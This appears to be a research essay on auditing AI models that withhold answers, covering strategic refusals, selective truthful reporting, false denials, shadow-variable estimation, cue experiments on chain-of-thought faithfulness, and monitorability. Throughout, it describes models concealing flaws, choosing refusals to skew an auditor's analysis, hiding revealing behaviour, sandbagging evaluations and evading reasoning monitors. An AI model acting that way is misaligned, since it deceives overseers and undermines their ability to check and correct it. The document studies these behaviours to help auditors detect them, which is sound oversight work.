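Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model may follow that training whether or not it gains from doing so. Unravelling depends on a sender who sees the answer and then decides whether to reveal it. Jiang distinguishes this from choosing a disclosure rule before seeing any information. A trained refusal is closer to such a rule, chosen by the developer, and the relevant stake is the developer's. For example, the Qwen3 models' evasions about Tiananmen Square reflect Chinese censorship, and we need not suppose that the models gain anything from them.

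Even when a system has no stake in staying silent, a trained rule can leave its answers missing not at random, for example when a filter blocks drafts because of their contents.

Trained refusals also make strategic ones harder to detect. Smith observes that the uninformed manager in Dye's 1985 model could equally be one who doesn't care about the price. Similarly, when a model often refuses because of its training, observers can more easily mistake a refusal that benefits the model for a trained one.

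Suppose a trained rule unrelated to the answers caused 200 of the 400 refusals, and the other 200 all conceal a yes. The honest answer is then yes for 300 of the 800 questions outside the rule, or 37.5%. The same share should hold for the 200 questions the rule blocked, so the share across all the questions is also 37.5%. It would be 16.7% if the rule had caused all 400 refusals and 50% if it had caused none.

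The auditor could estimate how many refusals the rule causes by asking about similar programs that someone else wrote. If the model refuses 20% of those questions, a trained rule probably accounts for about 200 of the refusals about its own 1,000 programs. This comparison fails if the model also has a stake in how the auditor judges other people's programs.

### Claims that nobody can check

Language models usually give answers without proof, and they can produce a false statement as easily as a true one. Economists call such communication cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more informative the messages can be.

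Suppose a system tells its operator what share of a computing budget a task needs, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The operator wants to provide exactly what the task needs, but the system is trying to get 0.1 more. If the operator believed precise figures, the system would add 0.1 to all of them. The operator would then subtract 0.1, the system would add more, and the figures would no longer show how much the task needs.

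A choice between "low" and "high" can still be informative. For it to work, a sender on the boundary between the two messages must do equally well with either (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). Here the boundary is 0.3. When the system says "low", the operator provides 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3. When it says "high", the operator provides 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. A system whose task needs 0.3 would like to receive 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it does equally well with either word.

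If the system wanted 0.05 more than the task needs, it could report one of three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or 0.47 to 1. If it wanted 0.25 more, the operator would learn nothing even from a choice between "low" and "high". Wolitzky notes that even when informative messages are possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

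The auditor faces a harder case, because the model wants approval whether or not a program is flawed. If the model is fully strategic and the auditor can't check its claims, its answer about a single program carries no information. The auditor can learn more by asking for a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller who knows which of two products is better for the buyer and gains equally from selling either. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and revealing it raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an auditor who will approve only one of two programs could ask which is safer. But because the model gains equally from either answer, even a slight preference for one program could decide its reply.

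These results assume perfectly strategic senders, but a language model may have learned habits of accuracy that it follows even against its interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two extremes, with many cases between them in which lying is possible but carries a penalty. Training a model against false statements might put it somewhere in between. Its unproven answers would then be more informative than the cheap-talk results suggest, though the auditor doesn't know how much more.

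### True statements, chosen selectively

A system can mislead without saying anything false. Zack M. Davis's blog post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

If the reporter chose those three flips before seeing them, each reported head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. The odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter instead mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06, so the same three true statements now suggest that the coin favours tails.

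A model summarising a program's test results can't include everything in a short answer, so an omission alone isn't suspicious. Milgrom analyses a buyer who has time for only k facts about a product. In his equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer infers that none of the others is more favourable than the worst one reported. If a model selects results to win approval and reports its five best out of 50, the auditor should infer that none of the other 45 is better than the fifth.

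In *Algorithms of Deception!*, Davis uses short computer programs to show how far selective reporting can shift an estimate. In one example, the outcome 4 occurs 1/16 of the time, and a program reports every 4 but only a fifth of the other outcomes. All its reports are true, yet 4 makes up about a quarter of them. Someone who knows the rule can correct for it by counting each reported outcome other than 4 five times.

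Another of his programs omits nothing but reports every 1 and every 4 as "1 or 4". A reader who splits these reports evenly between 1 and 4 concludes that 4 occurs 28% of the time. A model could do the same by describing both a harmless quirk and a serious vulnerability as "an issue that may affect behaviour". Here, knowing the rule doesn't recover the missing information, because nothing in the reports distinguishes 1 from 4, so the auditor would have to ask a more precise question.

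### Allowing for false denials

A model with a stake may prefer a false no to a refusal, since the refusal at least shows the auditor which answer is missing. Suppose that up to 100 of the 500 noes may be false denials. If 100 noes and all 400 refusals conceal a yes, there are 100 + 400 + 100 = 600 yeses, so the bounds widen from 10–50% to 10–60%. In general:

a ≤ P(yes) ≤ a + r + d

Here a is the share of questions with a reported yes, r is the share refused, and d is the largest share that could be false denials.

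The lower bound stays the same because the model has no reason to invent flaws in its own programs. An auditor who didn't know which answer the stake favoured would also have to allow for false yeses, and if up to 20 of the 100 answers might be false yeses, the lower bound would fall to 8%.

False denials have a larger effect on estimates that use the reported answers to infer the refused ones. If 100 noes are false, the honest answer is yes for 200 of the 600 answered questions, so the odds of yes are 0.5 instead of 0.2. If those odds are five times as high among the refused questions, the overall share of yes is 49%, compared with 30% when every reported answer is honest.

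The auditor needs evidence other than the model's answers to set the limit of 100. The auditor could pay an expert to check a random sample of the programs that the model said had no flaw. However, some of the wrong answers the expert found would be honest mistakes. The expert would also miss cases in which the model believed a sound program was flawed but said it wasn't, because those dishonest answers would happen to be true. The sample would therefore help the auditor choose a limit but wouldn't prove that the limit was correct.

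### Choosing omissions to steer the analysis

A system that understands how the auditor analyses the answers could choose its refusals to produce a particular conclusion. In the earlier password example, the honest answer was yes for 200 of the 400 programs that handle passwords and for 60 of the other 600. To hide this difference, the system could refuse 178 of the password questions whose honest answer is yes and answer everything else honestly. That leaves 22 yeses among 222 answers about password programs. An auditor who ignores refusals would find about 10% yeses in both groups and conclude that handling passwords makes no difference.

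Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, automated the search for patterns like this, which they call adversarial missingness. The attacker in their study supplies a table of data, can hide entries but not change them, and knows how the analyst will handle the gaps. A small neural network gives each entry a probability of being hidden, and the attacker simulates the resulting analysis. Training then adjusts the network to bring the simulated result closer to the attacker's target and to hide as little data as possible.

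In one demonstration, the attacker hid the value of one variable in 8.4% of cases, and the analyst filled each gap with the variable's average. The variable had helped sort cases into two classes, but its estimated effect fell close to zero, with a p-value of 0.688. (Researchers commonly require a value below 0.05 before they accept that an effect is real.) Accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so a routine performance check would probably not have revealed the attack.

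Koyuncu and colleagues then attacked four real data sets on house prices, wine quality, credit and diabetes. In each one they tried to make an important variable look irrelevant. The attack succeeded whenever it was designed for the method the analyst used. Hiding the same number of entries at random never succeeded. Most attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target variable's entries, but one on the house price data hid 40.2%.

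The attacks were less reliable when the analyst used a method the attacker hadn't expected, and those designed against replacing missing values with averages often failed against other methods. MICE, which predicts each missing value from the other variables, resisted best, but attacks still defeated it on the credit and diabetes data. Discarding the 30% of data points that seemed least useful restored the hidden effect in the house price data, but even discarding half did not restore it in the wine data.

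These experiments show that a low refusal rate is weak protection against a system that can choose its refusals this way. They don't show that a language model could or would do so, because the attacker was an optimisation program with access to the full table. An auditor can make the attacker's task harder by keeping the method of analysis secret and by comparing the results of several methods.

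The worst-case bounds offer better protection because they contain the true share however the system chose its refusals, as long as the reported answers are honest. For the password programs, the bounds run from 22 yeses in 400 (5.5%) to 200 in 400 (50%). The true share is 50%, the top of that range. Given these bounds, the auditor can't rule out a large difference between password programs and the others, for which the share is 10%.

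## Using other behaviour in place of the missing answer

The worst-case bounds on the auditor's 1,000 questions run from 10% to 50% because the auditor knows nothing about the 400 refused ones. The model's behaviour in another task might provide evidence about them. Suppose the auditor also asks the model to build each of the 1,000 programs into a larger application. The model completes every task and sometimes adds a safety check around the program, as a programmer might with code they didn't trust. Z is 1 when the model adds the check and 0 when it doesn't.

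The model added the check to 80 of the 100 programs it had called flawed (80%) and to 100 of the 500 it had called sound (20%). It added the check to 260 of the 400 programs it refused to discuss (65%). That is much closer to 80% than to 20%, so the model probably considers most of those programs flawed. If Z is a shadow variable, the auditor can calculate how many.

### The two conditions

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, define a shadow variable by two conditions:

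- Z is related to Y.
- Given Y, Z is unrelated to R.

A study of children's mental health in Connecticut illustrates the two conditions. The researchers wanted teachers' assessments, but some teachers sent none, possibly because of what they would have had to write. Every child had a report from a parent, though. Parents and teachers tend to agree about a child, so the parent's report meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, because once a teacher has formed a view of a child, what the parent wrote is unlikely to affect whether the teacher replies.

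In the auditor's case, the second condition means that the model adds the check to flawed programs equally often whether it admits the flaw or refuses to answer, and likewise for sound programs. The auditor can then apply the 80% and 20% from the answered questions to the refused ones. Let p be the share of refused questions whose honest answer is yes:

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.65

The solution is p = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The honest answer is therefore yes to 300 of the 400 refused questions, and to 400 of all 1,000, or 40%. This is the case k = 15 from the sensitivity analysis. The auditor had to assume a value of k in that analysis, but can now estimate it from the data.

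The check also helps with individual programs. The model considers 92% of the refused programs with the check to be flawed (240 of 260), compared with 43% of those without it (60 of 140).

The auditor never had to describe how the model decides what to refuse. Zhao and Ma (2019), in *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism*, regard this as a major advantage, because a statistical model of why answers are missing is nearly impossible to verify. Their method uses a rough guess at why answers are missing and still gives the right result in large samples if the guess is wrong, but it needs a correct statistical model of how Y depends on the observed variables.

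Both conditions only need to hold among questions on the same subject. Suppose the model adds the check to most programs that handle passwords, flawed or not, and also refuses questions about them more often. The check would then be more common among programs the model refused to answer questions about, for a reason unrelated to any flaw, so the auditor should do the calculation separately for each subject.

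The reported answers must also be honest. If 100 of the 500 noes are false denials, and the model adds the check to 80% of those programs too, the check appears in 32% of the reported noes instead of 20%. The formula then gives p = 0.69 and an overall share of 37.5%, although the true share is 50%.

Statisticians developed shadow variables for data about people. None of the statistical papers discussed here tests them on an AI system that withholds answers.

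### Why one behaviour can be enough

Without visible features, the selection model had more unknowns than independent numbers to determine them. For a yes-or-no answer Y and a yes-or-no shadow variable Z, Miao and colleagues count five unknowns and five independent numbers. Three of the unknowns describe how often each combination of Y and Z occurs, and the other two are the chances that the model answers when Y is yes and when Y is no. Three of the numbers come from the answered questions, one is the frequency of Z among the refused questions, and one is the overall answer rate.

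The first condition ensures that the equations don't repeat one another. If the model added the check to 20% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones, the auditor's equation would be 0.2p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2, which is true for every p. Without the second condition, the chance of an answer could depend on Z as well as Y, which would add two unknowns to the existing five.

With more than two possible answers, a relation between Z and Y is not enough, and the auditor needs a stronger condition called completeness. When Y and Z have a limited number of values, one can write their relation as a matrix, with a column for each honest answer and a row for each value of Z:

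| | Honest answer yes | Honest answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Check added | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No check | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Completeness means that this matrix has full column rank, so no column is a weighted sum of the others. If one were, the auditor could exchange one mixture of honest answers for another without changing how often each value of Z appears. The general definition, which also covers answers on a continuous scale, is that among reported answers, the only function of Y whose average is zero at every value of Z is the function that is zero everywhere.

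Suppose the auditor asks how serious each flaw is, and the honest answer can be "none", "minor" or "severe". The model adds the check to 20%, 50% and 80% of these programs respectively, and to 65% of the refused ones. That 65% could mean that 75% of the refused programs have severe flaws and 25% have none (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65), or that 50% have severe flaws and 50% have minor ones (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65). The matrix has three columns but only two rows, so it can't have full column rank.

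Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that a continuous answer, such as the amount of money a flaw could cost, requires at least one continuous shadow variable, and even that may not be enough. Miao and colleagues use a home's original price as a shadow variable to estimate missing answers about its current price in a Chinese survey.

### Bounds when the behaviour is incomplete

A behaviour that fails completeness can still narrow the bounds. In the severity example, the share of severe flaws among the refused programs could be anywhere from 0 to 100% without the check, but must lie between 50% and 75% with it. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give a general method for finding such bounds. They drop both completeness and the requirement that Z be related to Y, and call a variable that meets the remaining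 conditions a weak shadow variable. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest values that agree with the data. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions.

Adding a second behaviour never widens the bounds if it also meets the second condition. Suppose the model writes a warning comment for 90% of programs with severe flaws and 10% of all others, and it does so for 58% of the refused programs. Then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.58, so the share with severe flaws, s, is 60%. Combined with the 65% figure for the check, this implies that 30% of the refused programs have minor flaws and 10% have none.

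An auditor can answer some questions without a complete behaviour. If the auditor scores "none" as 0, "minor" as 1 and "severe" as 2, the frequency of the check rises by 30 percentage points with each step. The average score among the refused programs must then be (0.65 − 0.2)/0.3 = 1.5, even though the exact mixture of answers remains unknown.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. They had language models play customers with different personalities and decide whether to leave a rating, then hid the human rating whenever the simulated customer chose not to leave one. They used other prompts to have language models judge the conversations, and these judgements served as Z. Adding Z reduced the average gap between the bounds on the mean rating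 from 2.05 points to 0.23, or by about 89%. The midpoint of the range was, on average, within 0.06 points of the true mean.

Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conversation had resolved the customer's problem, gave the narrowest bounds, at 0.16 points. Two values of Z can't separate five ratings, but the researchers wanted only the average. The bounds may have been narrow because a yes became steadily more common as the rating rose, as in the severity example.

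The experiment also found a conflict between the two requirements for a useful Z, which should be closely related to Y but, given Y, unrelated to whether the customer responds. Prompts that included the customer's personality could predict the rating better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affect who leaves a rating. Narrow, factual questions asked from the viewpoint of a service auditor were the best compromise. Violations of the second requirement were small, with the chance of a response varying by less than 4.5 percentage points across values of Z at the same rating. This is encouraging for customer surveys, but the simulated customers had no reason to disguise how their conversations had gone, whereas a system that withholds answers may have a reason to disguise its behaviour.

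### When the system hides the behaviour too

Suppose the model recognises that the safety check reveals what it is withholding, and adds the check to 80% of the flawed programs it admits to but only 30% of those it refuses to discuss.

| | Check added as usual | Check hidden when silent |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, honest answer yes (300) | 240 have the check | 90 have the check |
| Refused, honest answer no (100) | 20 have the check | 20 have the check |
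| Share of all 400 with the check | 65% | 27.5% |
| Estimated p | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Estimated share of yes in all 1,000 | 40% | 15% |

The same formula now returns 15%, although the true share is still 40%. Ignoring the refusals would give the auditor 16.7%, which is slightly closer. If the check had appeared in less than 20% or more than 80% of the refused programs, p would have fallen outside 0 to 1, and the auditor would have known that something was wrong. But 27.5% is within those limits, and the answered questions look the same as before.

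A strategic system threatens the second condition in particular. In the Connecticut study, the teacher decided whether to reply and the parent filled in a separate form, so neither had to adjust to the other. Here, one model produces both the refusal and the check. If it has a reason to conceal that a program is flawed, it has the same reason to avoid acting as if the program is flawed. The auditor would notice if the model added the check to flawed programs no more often than to sound ones even when it admitted the flaws, because the check would then be unrelated to the answers. But the auditor would see no such sign if the model left the check out of flawed programs only when it refused to answer.

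One response is to calculate how much hiding would change the conclusion. When the check appears in 27.5% of the refused programs, the estimated overall share of yes answers depends on how often the model adds the check to the flawed programs among them. The estimate is 15% if the model adds it to 80% of those flawed programs, 20% if it adds it to 50%, and 40% if it adds it to 30%.

Chen and colleagues offer a more general version that allows the second condition to fail by a limited amount. The auditor chooses a factor c. Among programs with the same honest answer, the odds of a refusal for those with the check, and for those without it, may each differ from the odds for the whole group by at most a factor of c. With c = 1, the second condition holds exactly. With c = 1.5, the original data, where the check appeared in 65% of the refused programs, give a range from 35% to 46%.

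Allowing for the hiding in the table requires a much larger factor. The model refuses 300 of the 400 questions about programs it considers flawed, odds of 3 to 1. Without the check, it refuses 210 and answers 20, odds of 10.5 to 1, so c must be at least 3.5. The resulting range, 10% to 46%, is nearly as wide as the worst-case bounds, so an auditor who allows for this much hiding learns very little from the check.

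A randomised instruction can expose some failures. Suppose the auditor again asks half of the questions under a strict instruction and half under a relaxed one, and the model hides the check as in the table. This time, the strict half produces 10 yeses and 260 refusals, and the relaxed half produces 90 yeses and 140 refusals. If the honest answer is yes to 200 questions in each half, the formula gives an overall share of about 8% for the strict half and 22% for the relaxed half. The true shares should be about equal because the questions were split at random, so the disagreement shows that an assumption is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

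### Choosing behaviour that is hard to hide

A model can't suppress some kinds of behaviour without losing something. If the larger application crashes without the safety check, and the model benefits from completing the coding task, it must either reveal the flaw or fail the task. A comment in the code is a worse choice of Z because the model loses nothing by leaving it out.

Work that the model did before it had any reason to expect questions about flaws is less likely to be consistent with its later refusals. Asking the question and setting the coding task in separate conversations is weaker protection against this consistency, because a model that doesn't remember refusing can still apply the same rule each time it sees the same program. The separation helps most when the model can't tell that the auditor will compare the two tasks.

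The auditor can also use behaviour whose connection with the answer isn't obvious. The auditor might learn from the answered questions that some combination of variable names, test order and comment length predicts a yes. To hide this pattern, the model would have to identify the features the auditor was using or change its whole style of work. The auditor should choose the features using one part of the answered questions and measure the yes and no rates on another. Otherwise, chance patterns would make Z seem more closely related to Y than it is.

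None of these precautions guarantees the second condition, and the auditor can't use the refused questions to confirm it. The auditor could test a candidate behaviour on models with planted secrets, where researchers know the honest answers, but another system might hide things differently.

### The cost of a weak behaviour

A behaviour that is hard to connect with the answer may also be only slightly related to it, which makes the estimate much less precise. The auditor finds p by dividing by the gap between the yes and no rates:

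p = (rate among refused − rate when no) / (rate when yes − rate when no)

Dividing by a small gap magnifies any sampling error in the numerator. A percentage measured on 400 questions has a standard error of up to 2.5 points. With rates of 80% and 20%, the gap is 0.6 and the standard error in p is 2.5/0.6, or about 4 points. With rates of 55% and 45%, the gap is 0.1 and the standard error is 25 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so in the second case it would cover most or all of the range from 0 to 100%.

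These figures treat the yes and no rates as exact, but the 80% comes from only 100 reported yeses. Allowing for this raises the error in the first case to about 6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. With a gap of 10 points instead of 60, the auditor would need about 36 times as many questions for the same error.

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) found the same pattern in a more general setting. Earlier work mostly treated the relation between Z and Y as either present or absent. Bücker measured its strength on a scale from 0 to 1 and showed that the standard error is inversely proportional to this strength.

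Using a weak shadow variable can produce a larger error than ignoring the missing cases. In Bücker's simulation with a shadow variable of strength 0.05 and 500 cases, one method missed the true value by a median of 0.73, compared with 0.50 when the missing cases were ignored. A correction designed for weak relations reduced the error to 0.46, only slightly better than ignoring them.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also hide the problem. At the same strength and with 8,000 cases, 95% intervals for how much the answer affected whether it was missing contained the true value only about 90% of the time. A more careful method reached 95%, but in 93% of the simulations its intervals were unbounded on at least one side, because the data couldn't limit the effect there.

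Bücker shows that yes-or-no answers are safer, because when Z is too weak the careful method produces an interval that visibly fails to close. With answers on a continuous scale, the calculation can break down before covering all the possible values. Software may then report a finite interval that looks reliable but only marks where the calculation failed.

### When the clue also drives the silence

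Bücker then re-examined an earlier credit study he had co-authored. A German bank had received 9,780 loan applications and accepted 4,000, so it knew only whether those 4,000 applicants had repaid. The study needed a characteristic that predicted repayment but had no effect on acceptance once repayment was taken into account. It used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, because this was the weakest predictor of acceptance.

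Months at the address predicted repayment no better than chance. When Bücker scored how much each characteristic helped predict repayment, months at the address got 0.33. An unrelated variable typically scores about 0.5 on this scale, and the conventional minimum for a useful one is 10. The study had estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay. Bücker's 95% range for that figure was 1.6 to about 630,000, and he doesn't claim that this range is wide enough.

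None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked either. The credit bureau score was the only one above the minimum of 10, but it also strongly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club. All six characteristics he examined affected which loans were funded, and the credit score affected funding about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

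This is because a lender who wants to avoid defaults builds a score from whatever predicts them and accepts people according to that score. Any characteristic that improves the score therefore affects acceptance, which breaks the second condition. Using a characteristic that the score captures only partly doesn't help. In Bücker's calculations, its effect on acceptance and its usefulness for predicting repayment shrank together, until it could not improve the score.

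Whether the comparison holds for an AI system depends on why the system refuses. A lender relies on clues because it can't see who will default. A model that refuses because of what its honest answer would be already has that answer, so it doesn't need clues. Bücker's argument therefore doesn't rule out a shadow variable for such a model, and the main danger is that the model deliberately hides the behaviour that would serve as one.

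A separate moderation filter is more like the lender. If it has no access to the model's honest answer, it may block questions whose wording suggests that the answer will be embarrassing. The auditor then can't use that wording as Z, because whatever helps the filter predict the answer also affects the refusal.

Bücker suggests looking for characteristics that predict the outcome in a form the score can't use. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the square of a characteristic, but the score could use only the characteristic itself. The square predicted the outcome well and had almost no effect on selection. If a filter reacts only to single words, a particular combination of words might likewise predict the outcome with almost no effect on selection. The auditor could also use behaviour that the filter never examines, such as the safety checks the model adds in a separate coding task.

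## Changing the input to expose an influence the system does not mention

The auditor couldn't confirm that the safety check was a valid shadow variable. With an experiment, the auditor takes less on trust. The auditor adds one detail to the input, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the answers change. If they do, the detail influenced the model, even if its output omits or denies this.

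Changing the input can reveal a reason the model left out of its explanation. Suppose the auditor asks why the model called a program flawed, and the honest answer, Y, is that it relied on a comment in the code to that effect. If the model cites only a technical weakness, then R = 0, even though the explanation looks ordinary. Researchers usually look for the missing reason in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer.

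### A worked example

Suppose the comment reads "Security team: this program is unsafe". Programs that already carry such a comment probably have more flaws than others, so comparing them with the rest wouldn't isolate the comment's effect. The auditor must assign the comment at random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. A language model usually starts each conversation afresh, so the auditor can also ask the model about each of the 1,000 programs both with and without the comment.

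The model answers yes for 100 programs without the comment and for 400 with it. The comment therefore caused at least 300 of the 400 yes answers, and more if some of the original 100 programs no longer get a yes. The model's reasoning cites the comment as grounds for the answer in 90 of the 400. Even if the comment caused all 90 of those answers, the model acknowledges its influence in at most 30% of the yes answers the comment caused.

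It may acknowledge none, because the 90 mentions could all concern programs that the model would have called flawed anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove a general version of these limits. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of questions that get the cued answer without and with the cue, and let m be the share of cued answers that mention it. The cue must have caused at least this share of the cued answers:

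s = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The share of influenced answers that acknowledge the cue then lies in this range, cut off at 0 and 1:

(m + s − 1) / s ≤ share acknowledged ≤ m / s

Here s is 0.75 and m is 0.225, so the range is 0% to 30%. If the model had mentioned the comment in 200 of the 400 answers, the range would be 33% to 67%. Asking more questions wouldn't narrow the range. It shrinks to a single figure only when the model never gives the cued answer without the cue, so a good cue points to an answer the model would rarely choose by itself.

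The range describes the answers as a group. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether the cue caused a particular cued answer or the model would have given it anyway.

The same design can measure how much more a model withholds when it has a stake in staying silent. The auditor can use identical programs and change only the stated author, instead of comparing the model's own programs with similar ones by someone else. If the model refuses 400 questions when the prompt names it as the author and 200 when the prompt names someone else, the change of author accounts for at least 200 of the 400 refusals. The comparison fails if the model recognises its own code regardless of the stated author.

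### Answers that change by chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the comment had no effect and every program had a 10% chance of a yes on each run. Between the first run and the second, about 90 programs would switch to yes and about 90 would switch away. An auditor who counted every switch to yes as influence would be wrong about 90 times. Comparing the total number of yes answers in each run avoids this mistake because the switches in opposite directions roughly cancel. The difference of 300 in the example still has a sampling error of about 36 either way.

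To find out which questions a cue works on, researchers have to run each question many times. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, which runs each question 30 times under each condition. The researchers first kept every question on which the cue seemed to make the target behaviour more common. But when a cue does nothing, chance produces an apparent increase on about half the questions. Keeping only large increases removes most of these, but the measured effect is then too large because chance contributed to the increases that remain.

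They solve this by using 60% of the runs to select questions and the other 40% to measure the effect, so luck in the first set can't inflate the result in the second. This changed one of their own findings. In a test that gave a model a reason to answer badly, its reasoning had seemed to reveal the bad intention less often as training went on. After the correction, from about step 600 onwards, too few questions showed any real effect. The model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so there was little bad intention for its reasoning to reveal.

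### The first experiments on chains of thought

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They changed prompts to point towards one answer, for example by adding a supposed expert's opinion or by arranging the positions of the right answers to example questions in a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these changes consistently shifted the models' answers on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while the written reasoning didn't mention them.

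In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length by putting six kinds of cue into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Young reports that when a cue changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't easily explain the omissions.

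Yanda Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding good results made the models acknowledge cues somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led a model to exploit a cue for reward, the model mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time, probably because the reward depended only on the answer and so training did not favour mentioning the cue.

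### Which cues models acknowledge

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and again with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the cue. A second method searched for keywords and used a vote by three other models to settle unclear cases.

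| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags in the prompt contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
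| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that models find it harder to admit to social pressure than to discuss cheating. That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, but the second method, which uses keywords, puts the professor's opinion at the top of the list instead of near the bottom. Keywords are a loose test here because a chain of thought can mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. The finding about cheating cues is more secure because their rates are high under both methods.

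Chance could also have lowered the lowest figure, 35.5%. Young's sixth cue, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers, so chance probably accounts for no more than about that many changes per cue. If it accounts for 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, the rate among the remaining 464 could be as high as 50%.

Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible model update and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

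People who see only a model's final answer miss most of this evidence. Keywords for the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### The monitorability of reasoning

A safety team often does not need a complete account of a model's reasons, as long as the model's reasoning reveals misconduct. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a particular property of a system's behaviour from what the monitor sees. In one of the paper's tests, a model gets a cybersecurity question with or without a statement that it will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. More wrong answers with the statement suggest that the model is withholding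 correct options it knows, and the monitor looks for reasoning such as "So choose C to be wrong."

A monitor that always raised the alarm would catch every case, so the researchers multiply the share of cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. Constant alarms score 0 and random guesses score 0.25. They also tell the monitor that the model received the cue even when it didn't, so the monitor can distinguish the two conditions only by what the model wrote.

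Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly monitorable. Longer reasoning generally helped, and reinforcement learning had caused no material loss by that time.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

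OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The instructions can't explain the whole decrease in monitorability, though. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from Astra's system card, the technical report released with the model, that reports decreases in OpenAI's standard evaluations too. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Astra may misbehave less than Sol, but its reasoning is also less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

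Training can make a model easier or harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several earlier models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects one if such pressure is strong enough. Fu and colleagues trained three small models to describe what a cue contributed to their decisions. Scores based on the upper limit of acknowledged influence rose in all 27 comparisons, and scores based on the lower limit rose in 26. On one task, the upper score rose by 12.45 points but the lower one fell by 6.22, so the data there don't establish an improvement. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would persist if the models were told to evade a monitor.

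### Unknown, unnecessary or withheld

A cue experiment shows that a detail in the input changed the answer, but not that the system represents this fact about itself. If it doesn't, it can leave the cue out of its explanation without withholding anything. The omission is equally harmful in both cases to an auditor who relies on the explanation, but the remedy differs, because a model can't be made to report information it doesn't have.

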